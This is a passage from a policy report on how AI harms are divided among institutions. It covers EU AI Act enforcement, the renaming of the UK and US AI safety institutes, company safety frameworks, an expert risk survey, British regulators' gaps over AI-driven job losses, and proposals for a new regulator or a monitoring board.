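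Regulators also have limited staff. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Its staff would have less time to examine dangerous capabilities if they also had to study the labour market.

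These are good reasons to limit the duties, but they don't justify a narrow definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition from the duties. The law could recognise that any model may contribute to systemic risk, but apply the strictest duties only to models above a certain level of computing or ability, or to companies above a certain size. Regulators would keep a clear rule, and a risk would not stop being systemic just because older models caught up. Providers would still need remedies that could protect jobs.

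In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that rules built around separate models and systems are likely to miss risks that arise when AI agents operate in the real world. They also find that the AI Act does not adequately address whether people share fairly in the benefits of agents, a question that better-behaved agents would not resolve.

### Enforcement since August 2026

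The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, test models, demand corrections and impose fines. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. When enforcement began, the Commission listed the large-scale harms that providers must address. Help Net Security reports that the list included the four specified risks, as well as threats to fundamental rights. It did not mention jobs, the environment or concentrated power.

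The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office used one set to ask about safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also asked them how they complied with copyright law.

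Reports differ on who received which questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (11 October 2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, and notes that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Neither account mentions questions about employment, energy use or market power.

The Commission has also threatened stronger action. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could stop a model that had escaped its developer's control, but it would do little for junior accountants if their firms could switch to another model the next day.

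In practice, the EU's category of systemic risk mostly covers safety and security. Three of the four specified risks mainly concern people who use models to do harm, and the fourth concerns models that escape control. The Code's remedies and the Commission's first questions about systemic risk follow the same division. The first track is broader because it requires providers to consider harm to society as a whole, but it lets them decide which of those harms are systemic.

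The AI Office could make more use of the first track without a new law. Signatories must consider relevant information from the office when they list risks. The office could send them studies of junior hiring, then check whether they gave good reasons in their reports for leaving displacement out. It could also ask providers for anonymised figures on which occupations' tasks their customers hand over to models. Labour ministries could use those figures to decide where to look for missing jobs, even though the providers could not replace those jobs.

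## What safety and security institutes, reports and company frameworks cover

The EU's AI Office must use the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Government research institutes, scientific reviews and AI companies can choose more freely which harms they study. Some of the best known have narrowed their stated scope since 2025, but most harms that fit neither a safety nor a security framing had little coverage before then.

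### The British institute's first remit

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included exploring every risk from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit, told a House of Commons committee that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk.

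The detailed plan was narrower. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set four early priorities for testing:

- abilities that could help people do harm, such as writing malware or acquiring weapons;
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions;
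- weaknesses in the safeguards that protect models;
- loss of control.

Jobs and concentrated power came up only in the foreword, and neither became a testing priority. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote there that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and put more unaccountable power into the hands of a few. She mentioned energy only as something AI might make cleaner and more plentiful.

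The institute also had no power to regulate companies or decide whether they could release a model. If it had found that a model would eliminate thousands of jobs, it could only have told others.

### Where the work on bias went

On 14 February 2025 Donelan's Labour successor, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that governments could not ignore risks from the models themselves. But the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

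Kyle had insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

Kyle's letter did name two programmes dealing with bias and freedom of speech. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition. The other was the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are safe and responsible to use.

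The Challenge was small and nearly over when Kyle wrote his letter in February 2025. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), it began in 2023, provided just over £465,000 and paid for four projects on bias in higher education, finance, healthcare and recruitment. DSIT says it ended in March 2025. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, shows that King's College London's £37,040 contract already had an end date of 31 March when Kyle wrote.

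Work on AI assurance continued. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the Challenge had recently concluded and called assurance a key pillar of the government's plans. By December another minister, Kanishka Narayan, was relying mainly on existing law, and pointed to data protection, equality legislation and sector regulators.

The most disputed result of the renaming was a loss of attention to bias, but bias usually fits the safety framing. A hiring model that marks down older applicants, for example, is doing something its developer didn't intend, and engineers can test for that and try to fix it. A safety institute was therefore well equipped to study bias.

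### The societal research that stayed

The renamed institute kept much of its other work on society and added more. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade body techUK (2025) discussed that May, lists six kinds of risk. Four concern cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, and AI systems that act without proper human oversight. The other two are "human influence" and "societal resilience".

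The human influence team studies persuasion, emotional bonds with chatbots and influence that users don't notice. The societal resilience programme, new in 2025, was to track how people and organisations use AI and to model large-scale risks, including overreliance on AI, instability when many AI agents interact, and labour market changes that threaten economic stability. The labour market was not among the institute's priorities in 2023, but the institute included it in its research after the renaming.

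| | Testing priorities in 2023 | Research agenda in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias** | Included | Outside the institute's focus |
| **Labour displacement** | Not listed | Listed as a threat to economic stability |
| **Epistemic degradation** | Manipulation and trust in institutions | Persuasion, overreliance and mass AI-generated content |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Loss of control, mainly through models' own abilities | The same, plus overreliance and AI built into core infrastructure |
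| **Power concentration** | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Environmental damage** | Not listed | Not listed |

The gaps already existed in 2023, before the renaming. The new name made them easier to see, because a "security" institute is less likely than a "safety" institute to seem to deal with every harm from AI.

The AI Security Institute's published results have been more selective than its agenda. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers societal impacts closely tied to models' abilities and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". It covers three subjects in detail.

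In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, AI improved people's political knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The institute also studied emotional dependence. In a representative survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When one companion service failed, posts in an online community for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many posters described anxiety or restlessness. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes longer studies by the institute in which people wanted more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

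For its third subject, finance, the institute classified more than 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to outside services. Earlier tools mostly let agents read and analyse data, but new ones increasingly let them carry out transactions such as transferring assets. This is relevant to gradual disempowerment, although a tool's existence doesn't show how many people have handed decisions over to it.

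The AI Security Institute also offers grants for research on AI's effects beyond the models themselves. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists examples of suitable questions, including how much reliance on AI is acceptable and how existing power dynamics affect it. A researcher could use such a grant to study a tax office that can't work without its AI model.

### The American centre and the international report

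The US Commerce Department narrowed the focus of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, when it turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre that its national security evaluations should concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests of models can demonstrate these risks, but they cannot demonstrate harms such as a fall in junior hiring.

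The International AI Safety Report also became narrower. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies were assessing the wider concerns.

The 2026 report's chapter on systemic risks still covers only two subjects, labour markets and human autonomy. An Indian minister writes in a foreword that the report also reviews concentration of power, but the table of contents lists no section on it. The change of scope left out the environment, which the previous edition had covered.

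Bengio and colleagues want to complement the work of other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created this panel in 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, a mandate wide enough to include data centres' use of electricity and water. But the two groups are separate, so if one drops a subject, the other doesn't have to take it up. If the panel covered the environment only briefly, governments would lose a regular international review of a harm that is already measurable.

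### What companies promise to look for

Many AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a document describing which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

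The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score indicates. Scoring also involves judgement, and companies often revise their frameworks.

The frameworks focus mostly on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. Better procedures for finding unknown risks might not help much with job losses, though, because that risk is already well known. A company would have to decide to include job losses in its framework.

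Legal enforcement gives companies a reason to leave such harms out of their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If junior hiring collapses, a developer whose framework promised to limit its model's effect on that hiring has broken its promise and could be fined, unlike a developer that never made one.

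Companies study some of these harms outside their frameworks. Google measured how much energy its prompts use, and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude helped economists interpret the fall in young people's employment. Outsiders could hardly get this information elsewhere. But unlike a threshold in a framework, this research comes with no promise to act, so a company can publish worrying findings about employment without changing its product.

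### What 272 experts worried about

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about their concerns, which can be compared with these remits. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from each other with less pressure to agree with the most senior person.

The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". In the second case, the average chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five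 risks:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic efforts | Fit with safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | 12% | Good |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 12% | Good |
| **Environmental harm** | 12% | Poor |
| **Inequality and unemployment** | 11% | Poor |
| **Power centralisation** | 11% | Partial, when someone seizes power deliberately |

The institutes and companies put most of their effort into the first two rows. The other three closely match harms in the "neither" cell. These numbers are not enough to conclude that more than half of the gravest risks from AI are going unattended.

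An average can hide deep disagreement. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other 20 put it at 50%, the average is 11.6%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. These experts were specialists in AI risk, and many had volunteered. Earlier research suggests that specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

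The definition of catastrophe was loose too, because it included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. A million workers who each lost $20,000 a year for five years would together lose $100 billion. That would be a serious harm, but much less serious than a million deaths. During a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. Forecasters in tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%.

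Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% line is arbitrary. Misaligned AI fell just below it, at 9%. The estimate for power centralisation without new protections was 18%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 25%, so a difference of two or three points between risks means little.

Another question in the survey avoids most of these problems. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, without estimating probabilities or applying a definition of catastrophe. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and power centralisation came second, with 24%. Disinformation came third, followed by the loss of a shared view of reality and dangerous capabilities, both at about 22%. These are the opinions of people who chose to work on AI risk, but they suggest that concern about concentrated power and damage to knowledge doesn't depend on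 how the survey defined catastrophe.

The experts also thought the structural risks could be reduced. They estimated that pragmatic efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about 39% and from competition between developers by about 58%, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities. The survey didn't specify the efforts, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

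### The case for narrow remits

Even if these risks deserve more attention, safety and security institutes may not be the right bodies to provide it. Saeri and colleagues argue that structural problems are matters for competition policy, labour protection and governance, and that developers' safety teams can't solve them with technical safeguards.

Expertise is one reason to keep the remits narrow. The British institute has hired specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biology. DSIT's original plan also noted that only governments can run some national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university economist can study junior hiring without a security clearance, but can't use classified information to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

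Narrow subjects are also easier to measure. The British institute found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. A minister can follow that trend, whereas economists still disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI.

Political survival may be an equally important reason for the institutes' narrow remits. A Conservative government founded the British institute and a Labour government kept it. Kyle wrote that the institute's new focus matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey. The American institute also survived a change of government, under a new name. Nobody can know whether either institute would have lasted if it had been responsible for bias, jobs and energy, but each of those subjects would have brought it more opponents.

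The Center for AI Policy warned against focusing only on misuse, which it compared to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. Its preferred remit would cover both concerns, but not the harms that well-built AI causes when nobody misuses it, just as a safe, well-flown aeroplane still makes noise over the houses below.

Narrow remits work if another body is responsible for the harms they leave out. The Fairness Innovation Challenge is a poor precedent, because it had only five weeks left to run when Kyle cited it. A better handover would name a permanent body and give it a budget and the information it needs. Institutes that test models could supply some of that information, since they already have working relationships with AI companies that a labour ministry would take years to build. The British institute plans to collect data on how businesses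 use AI, and the ministry could use that data to decide which occupations to watch, even if the institute never studied unemployment itself.

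## How sectoral regulators divide these harms

If institutes that test models leave unemployment and concentrated power to others, most of the work falls to sectoral regulators, which are public bodies with powers over one field, such as employment, competition, media, energy or data protection. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI, but none that deals only with AI.

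Even with so many regulators, there may be no single body with the mandate, information and powers to act on a given harm as a whole. The table lists the closest body for each harm and that body's main power.

| Harm | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour displacement** | Employment tribunals can award pay to staff whose employer failed to consult them about mass redundancies | The Department of Labor funds retraining, and courts enforce 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | National authorities receive advance notice of mass redundancies | Jobs that firms never advertise |
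| **Epistemic degradation** | Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine broadcasters and online platforms | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices | The European Commission can fine very large platforms | Skills and public sources that decline while AI gives accurate answers |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | The National Audit Office examines how well departments spend money | The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies | The Court of Auditors audits EU spending | Reliance on AI across the private economy |
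| **Power concentration** | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block mergers and order companies to sell businesses | The FTC and the Justice Department can ask courts to do the same | The Commission can block mergers and regulate the largest platforms | Political influence that companies gain lawfully |
| **Environmental damage** | The Environment Agency licenses water use in England, and Ofgem regulates power networks | State commissions set electricity prices, and the Environmental Protection Agency limits pollution | National regulators license sites, and the Commission collects data on their energy use | AI's combined footprint across sites and countries |

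Regulators' powers are weakest for gradual disempowerment. An auditor could report that a tax office can no longer work without its AI model, but couldn't order the office to train more staff. Competition authorities have much stronger powers, but a company doesn't break competition law by lobbying successfully against a tax.

### Gaps, overlaps and missing totals

Dividing a harm between regulators can leave gaps where nobody has the power to act. For example, British employers must consult staff collectively if they plan to dismiss 20 or more people at one site within 90 days. An accounting firm that stops hiring beginners dismisses nobody, so this duty doesn't apply.

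Regulators' rules can also overlap or conflict. An employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to test whether its hiring software discriminates, but data protection law restricts the use of this sensitive information. There are good reasons for both discrimination law and data protection law, but a cautious employer may decide not to test at all. In the EU, Hacker and colleagues report concerns that rules on platforms, finance, media, elections and AI could require conflicting or duplicate risk assessments.

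Regulators can also miss the total scale of a harm when each sees only its own share and nobody adds them up. A bank regulator might know that several banks rely on one AI company, while a health regulator knows the same about hospitals and the tax office knows it about itself. Each might find the reliance it sees acceptable without realising how much of the country depends on that company.

Saeri and colleagues note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse or when those responsible aren't the ones harmed. The experts they surveyed considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to developers and to a group that included governments, regulators and standards bodies. Each body in that group can reasonably expect another to act.

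### A company automates its customer service

A hypothetical British broadband company with 5,000 customer service staff introduces AI agents that answer most calls and emails well, so customers wait less. Over 18 months the company dismisses 2,500 people and doesn't replace another 1,500 who leave.

| Authority | What it may ask about this company | What it may ask about many companies |
|---|---|---|
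| **Employment tribunals** | Did the company consult its staff and choose fairly whom to dismiss? | Nothing, because tribunals decide the cases that people bring |
| **Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC)** | Did the change put women, older people or disabled people at an unjustified disadvantage? | Whether an industry treats such groups unfairly |
| **Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator** | Did the company use call recordings and staff records lawfully? Could people challenge important automated decisions? | Whether an industry misuses personal data |
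| **CMA** | Did the company or its AI supplier break competition or consumer law? | Whether a whole market works badly for customers |
| **AI Security Institute** | Is the underlying model dangerous? | How AI is changing work, but only with voluntary cooperation |

In the consultation, the company must discuss ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number and soften their effects. It can then go ahead. The 1,500 unfilled posts don't count towards the redundancies.

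The company would face more scrutiny if it used software to choose whom to dismiss. The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk, although the resulting duties don't start until December 2027. An AI customer service agent that replaces the same workers isn't high-risk under that heading, so workers have more protection from software that selects them for dismissal than from software that does their jobs.

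Equality law depends on which groups lose out. If women made up 45% of the company's staff but 70% of those it dismissed, the company might have to justify its choice. The EHRC would have little to investigate if the dismissals fell evenly on every group, however many people lost their jobs.

The CMA comes closest to being able to examine structural harm. It can investigate a whole market even if no company has broken the law, but it can order changes only if it finds that something is harming competition. If ten broadband companies automated their call centres and cut their prices, the CMA might conclude that competition was working well. In the United States, the FTC has a similarly broad power to make companies supply information for a study without suspecting them of anything. It has used this power to examine cloud companies' investments in AI developers, but its remit is competition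 and consumer protection.

Suppose 20 companies do the same as the broadband company, together dismissing 50,000 people and leaving 30,000 posts unfilled. Officials could add up the redundancy notices that employers must send to the government, but they would miss the unfilled posts, which are three-eighths of the lost jobs. The Office for National Statistics could find more of them, because it can legally require businesses to answer its surveys, but it has no power to act on the results. Ministers have that power, but none of the authorities in the table has a duty to report the total to them.

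### Forums, units and state laws

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. It mainly addresses overlaps between their responsibilities. In a one-year pilot that began in 2024, companies could get informal advice on AI or digital services from all four regulators at once.

The CMA and the ICO had already worked together on Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, which track people between websites, from Chrome. The change promised more privacy but might have given Google an advantage over other advertising companies. In 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to the CMA, which oversaw them with the ICO's help. Google later dropped the plan. Such cooperation can stop one regulator from undermining another, but the forum has no powers of its own, and none of its members is responsible for employment,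 equality, energy or the environment.

Britain also announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers. The unit could count the 80,000 jobs in the example. It has no authority over the companies, and its value will depend on whether ministers give it good data and act on its advice.

American states have mostly regulated decisions about individual workers. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires them to tell workers about its use. From January 2027, California's privacy rules require larger businesses to notify people before software replaces human judgement in such decisions. Neither measure would stop a company from automating a whole department.

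New York City has enforced its law requiring bias audits of hiring software since 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers can decide whether the law covers their software, so the missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke it.

New York State has tried to get closer to a total count of jobs lost to AI and automation. Since 2025, it has asked employers that report mass layoffs whether either contributed. But employers judge the cause themselves, and the form leaves out people who were never hired.

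### A single British regulator

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses and several parties, proposed a larger change on 14 September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". People can therefore suffer harm and have no way to get redress.

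The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. The committee also thought that developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants a law that places duties on everyone in the supply chain, with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a single independent body to oversee AI. That body would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

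Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's proposals would require approval before anyone could supply or use systems with a high risk of harming human rights. The committee would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

The proposal would help the dismissed call-centre workers if software had selected them, because they would learn about it and have somewhere to complain. It would do less for those who lost their jobs because the AI agents answered calls well. The committee focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and a lawful dismissal needn't violate any of these. The new body's duty to monitor harms could include job losses, but Parliament would have to write that into the law.

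Not everyone agrees that Britain needs a new regulator. In a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper said that existing regulators should apply a set of common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. The ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO has an interest in keeping its responsibilities, but it also knows its own powers well. A February hearing with witnesses from Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC, listed in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), was partly about funding. Computer Weekly reported that dealing with AI's harms to human rights would take more funding and closer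 cooperation between regulators.

Campaigners have made proposals similar to the committee's. Open Rights Group wants a watchdog, independent of government and industry, that answers to Parliament and can block AI deployments or require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Sophie Sheldon, a lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, said pressure for a single legislative answer was growing whether or not the government created a single regulator.

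In November, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of powers to inspect models, halt their use or require companies to report incidents. None of the ten gaps is about employment, although the committee took evidence on AI and the future of the workforce in April and plans further reports. The committee also asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together, which could expose gaps and overlaps between regulators.

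The UK government had two months to answer the human rights committee. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In July 2024, ministers had promised legislation on the most powerful models. According to evidence published by UK Parliament, the government described the scope of its planned bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have left out most AI already in use.

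### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case for relying on existing institutions. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new kind of being that might escape human control. They list job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power and a polluted information ecosystem among AI's systemic risks. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a sudden catastrophe, because they come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests.

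One proposed approach is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. For structural harms, this includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, strengthening welfare systems and compensating people who lose out from automation. Governments could also tax AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Labour ministries, tax authorities and competition agencies already do this kind of work. Most of these policies would be useful even if forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong.

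Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer "polycentric" governance, in which several regulators share responsibility and ideally compete. A single authority that controls who may build or use powerful AI could concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed if it failed. They add that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so it couldn't comply with rules that made it responsible for all of them. The broadband company, for example, knows much more than its AI supplier about what will happen to its staff.

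Existing policy tools may work well against concentrated power. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali compares the concentrated cloud market to the railways that once carried most American coal. Governments regulated the railways' prices. They could similarly require cloud companies to serve competitors on equal terms, make switching providers easier and, if necessary, separate their businesses.

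Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, argues that the case against restrictive rules in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as labour displacement and environmental damage. On this view, people who take the phrase "normal technology" to mean that governments needn't do much are misreading it.

The success of this approach depends heavily on how quickly AI changes the labour market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to be slow, because companies must build products, reorganise work and comply with regulations before a new ability affects many jobs. If they are right, ministries can adapt as the evidence arrives. But if 20 companies can replace most of their call-centre staff within 18 months, retraining programmes that take three years to set up will come too late.

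Resilience also depends on government coordination. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this is difficult in the United States, where decades of accumulated procedures and vetoes have weakened the state. Resilience requires legislation, funding, early warning systems and cooperation between agencies. They discuss this mainly with cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but a labour ministry needs the same things to respond to missing jobs.

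### A board that watches totals

After the 2008 financial crisis exposed the limits of checking banks one at a time, governments created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole:

- The international Financial Stability Board monitors risks and makes recommendations, but can't compel countries to follow them.
- The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations. Authorities that receive a recommendation must act or explain why they haven't.
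- The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a large financial company under stricter supervision.
- The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can make recommendations to Britain's financial regulators and, for certain tools, give them orders.

British regulators limit the overall share of new mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. A family that borrows five times its income may repay without difficulty, but if a large share of families borrow that much, their debt could make a recession worse. In 2014 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times income make up no more than 15% of new mortgages. In 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the share across all lenders stayed near that level.

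A similar board for AI would need measures of each harm, for example:

- employment of young people in exposed occupations, including posts that firms leave unfilled;
- how often different employers' software rejects the same applicants;
- how many essential services depend on the same AI supplier;
- how many reporters cover local news;
- how much electricity and water data centres use in each area.

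To collect these figures, the board would need the power to demand data from employers, AI developers and other regulators, with protection for personal and commercial information. It would also need the power to publish its warnings without a minister's permission. Regulators and ministers would have to answer its recommendations by a deadline.

Giving the board power to issue orders would be harder to justify. The Financial Policy Committee can limit risky mortgages because regulators already control how banks lend. An equivalent limit on automated call centres would require the board to decide which companies may cut their costs, a choice that belongs to an elected parliament.

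Financial regulators also have the advantage that losses, debts and capital are all sums of money, which a board can add up, whereas lost careers, weaker skills and falling water tables have no common unit. Hacker and colleagues cite work showing that computer scientists, social scientists, engineers and lawyers can each model systemic risk in reasonable but incompatible ways. They also report a concern that platform and AI regulators have less explicit mandates and measures than financial regulators, and so a weaker democratic basis for their decisions. A board for AI could publish a separate measure for each harm instead of one overall score, and Parliament could decide which measures to include.

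A regulator can identify a risk and still fail to prevent it. In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined the danger that pension funds using borrowed money would have to sell government bonds quickly. In September 2022 many did, and the Bank bought about £19 billion of bonds to steady the market. A board for AI could fail in the same way, and it would have less certain data and no equivalent of a central bank to step in.

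Funding a new board might also take money from the regulators. With £13 million a year, a government could give £1 million to each of Britain's 13 regulators or spend it all on a new board. If the regulators can't investigate the problems they already know about, more warnings won't help. But even with more money, the regulators could each examine their own part of the call-centre case without any of them counting the 80,000 lost jobs.

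The two positions are easier to reconcile than the argument over a single regulator suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a single regulator for everything, but they recommend early warning systems and closer monitoring of how people use AI. A board that measures totals and leaves enforcement to existing bodies would fit their approach. The human rights committee's proposal goes further by adding approvals and sanctions, but a government could adopt the monitoring first.

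Britain could begin with its existing work unit. Parliament could give the unit access to the statistics office's surveys, require it to publish estimates of unfilled posts as well as dismissals, and require the responsible minister to reply within three months. If the estimates showed that 80,000 customer service jobs had gone, the minister could fund retraining, change unemployment benefits or leave the market alone, but would have to explain the decision publicly.
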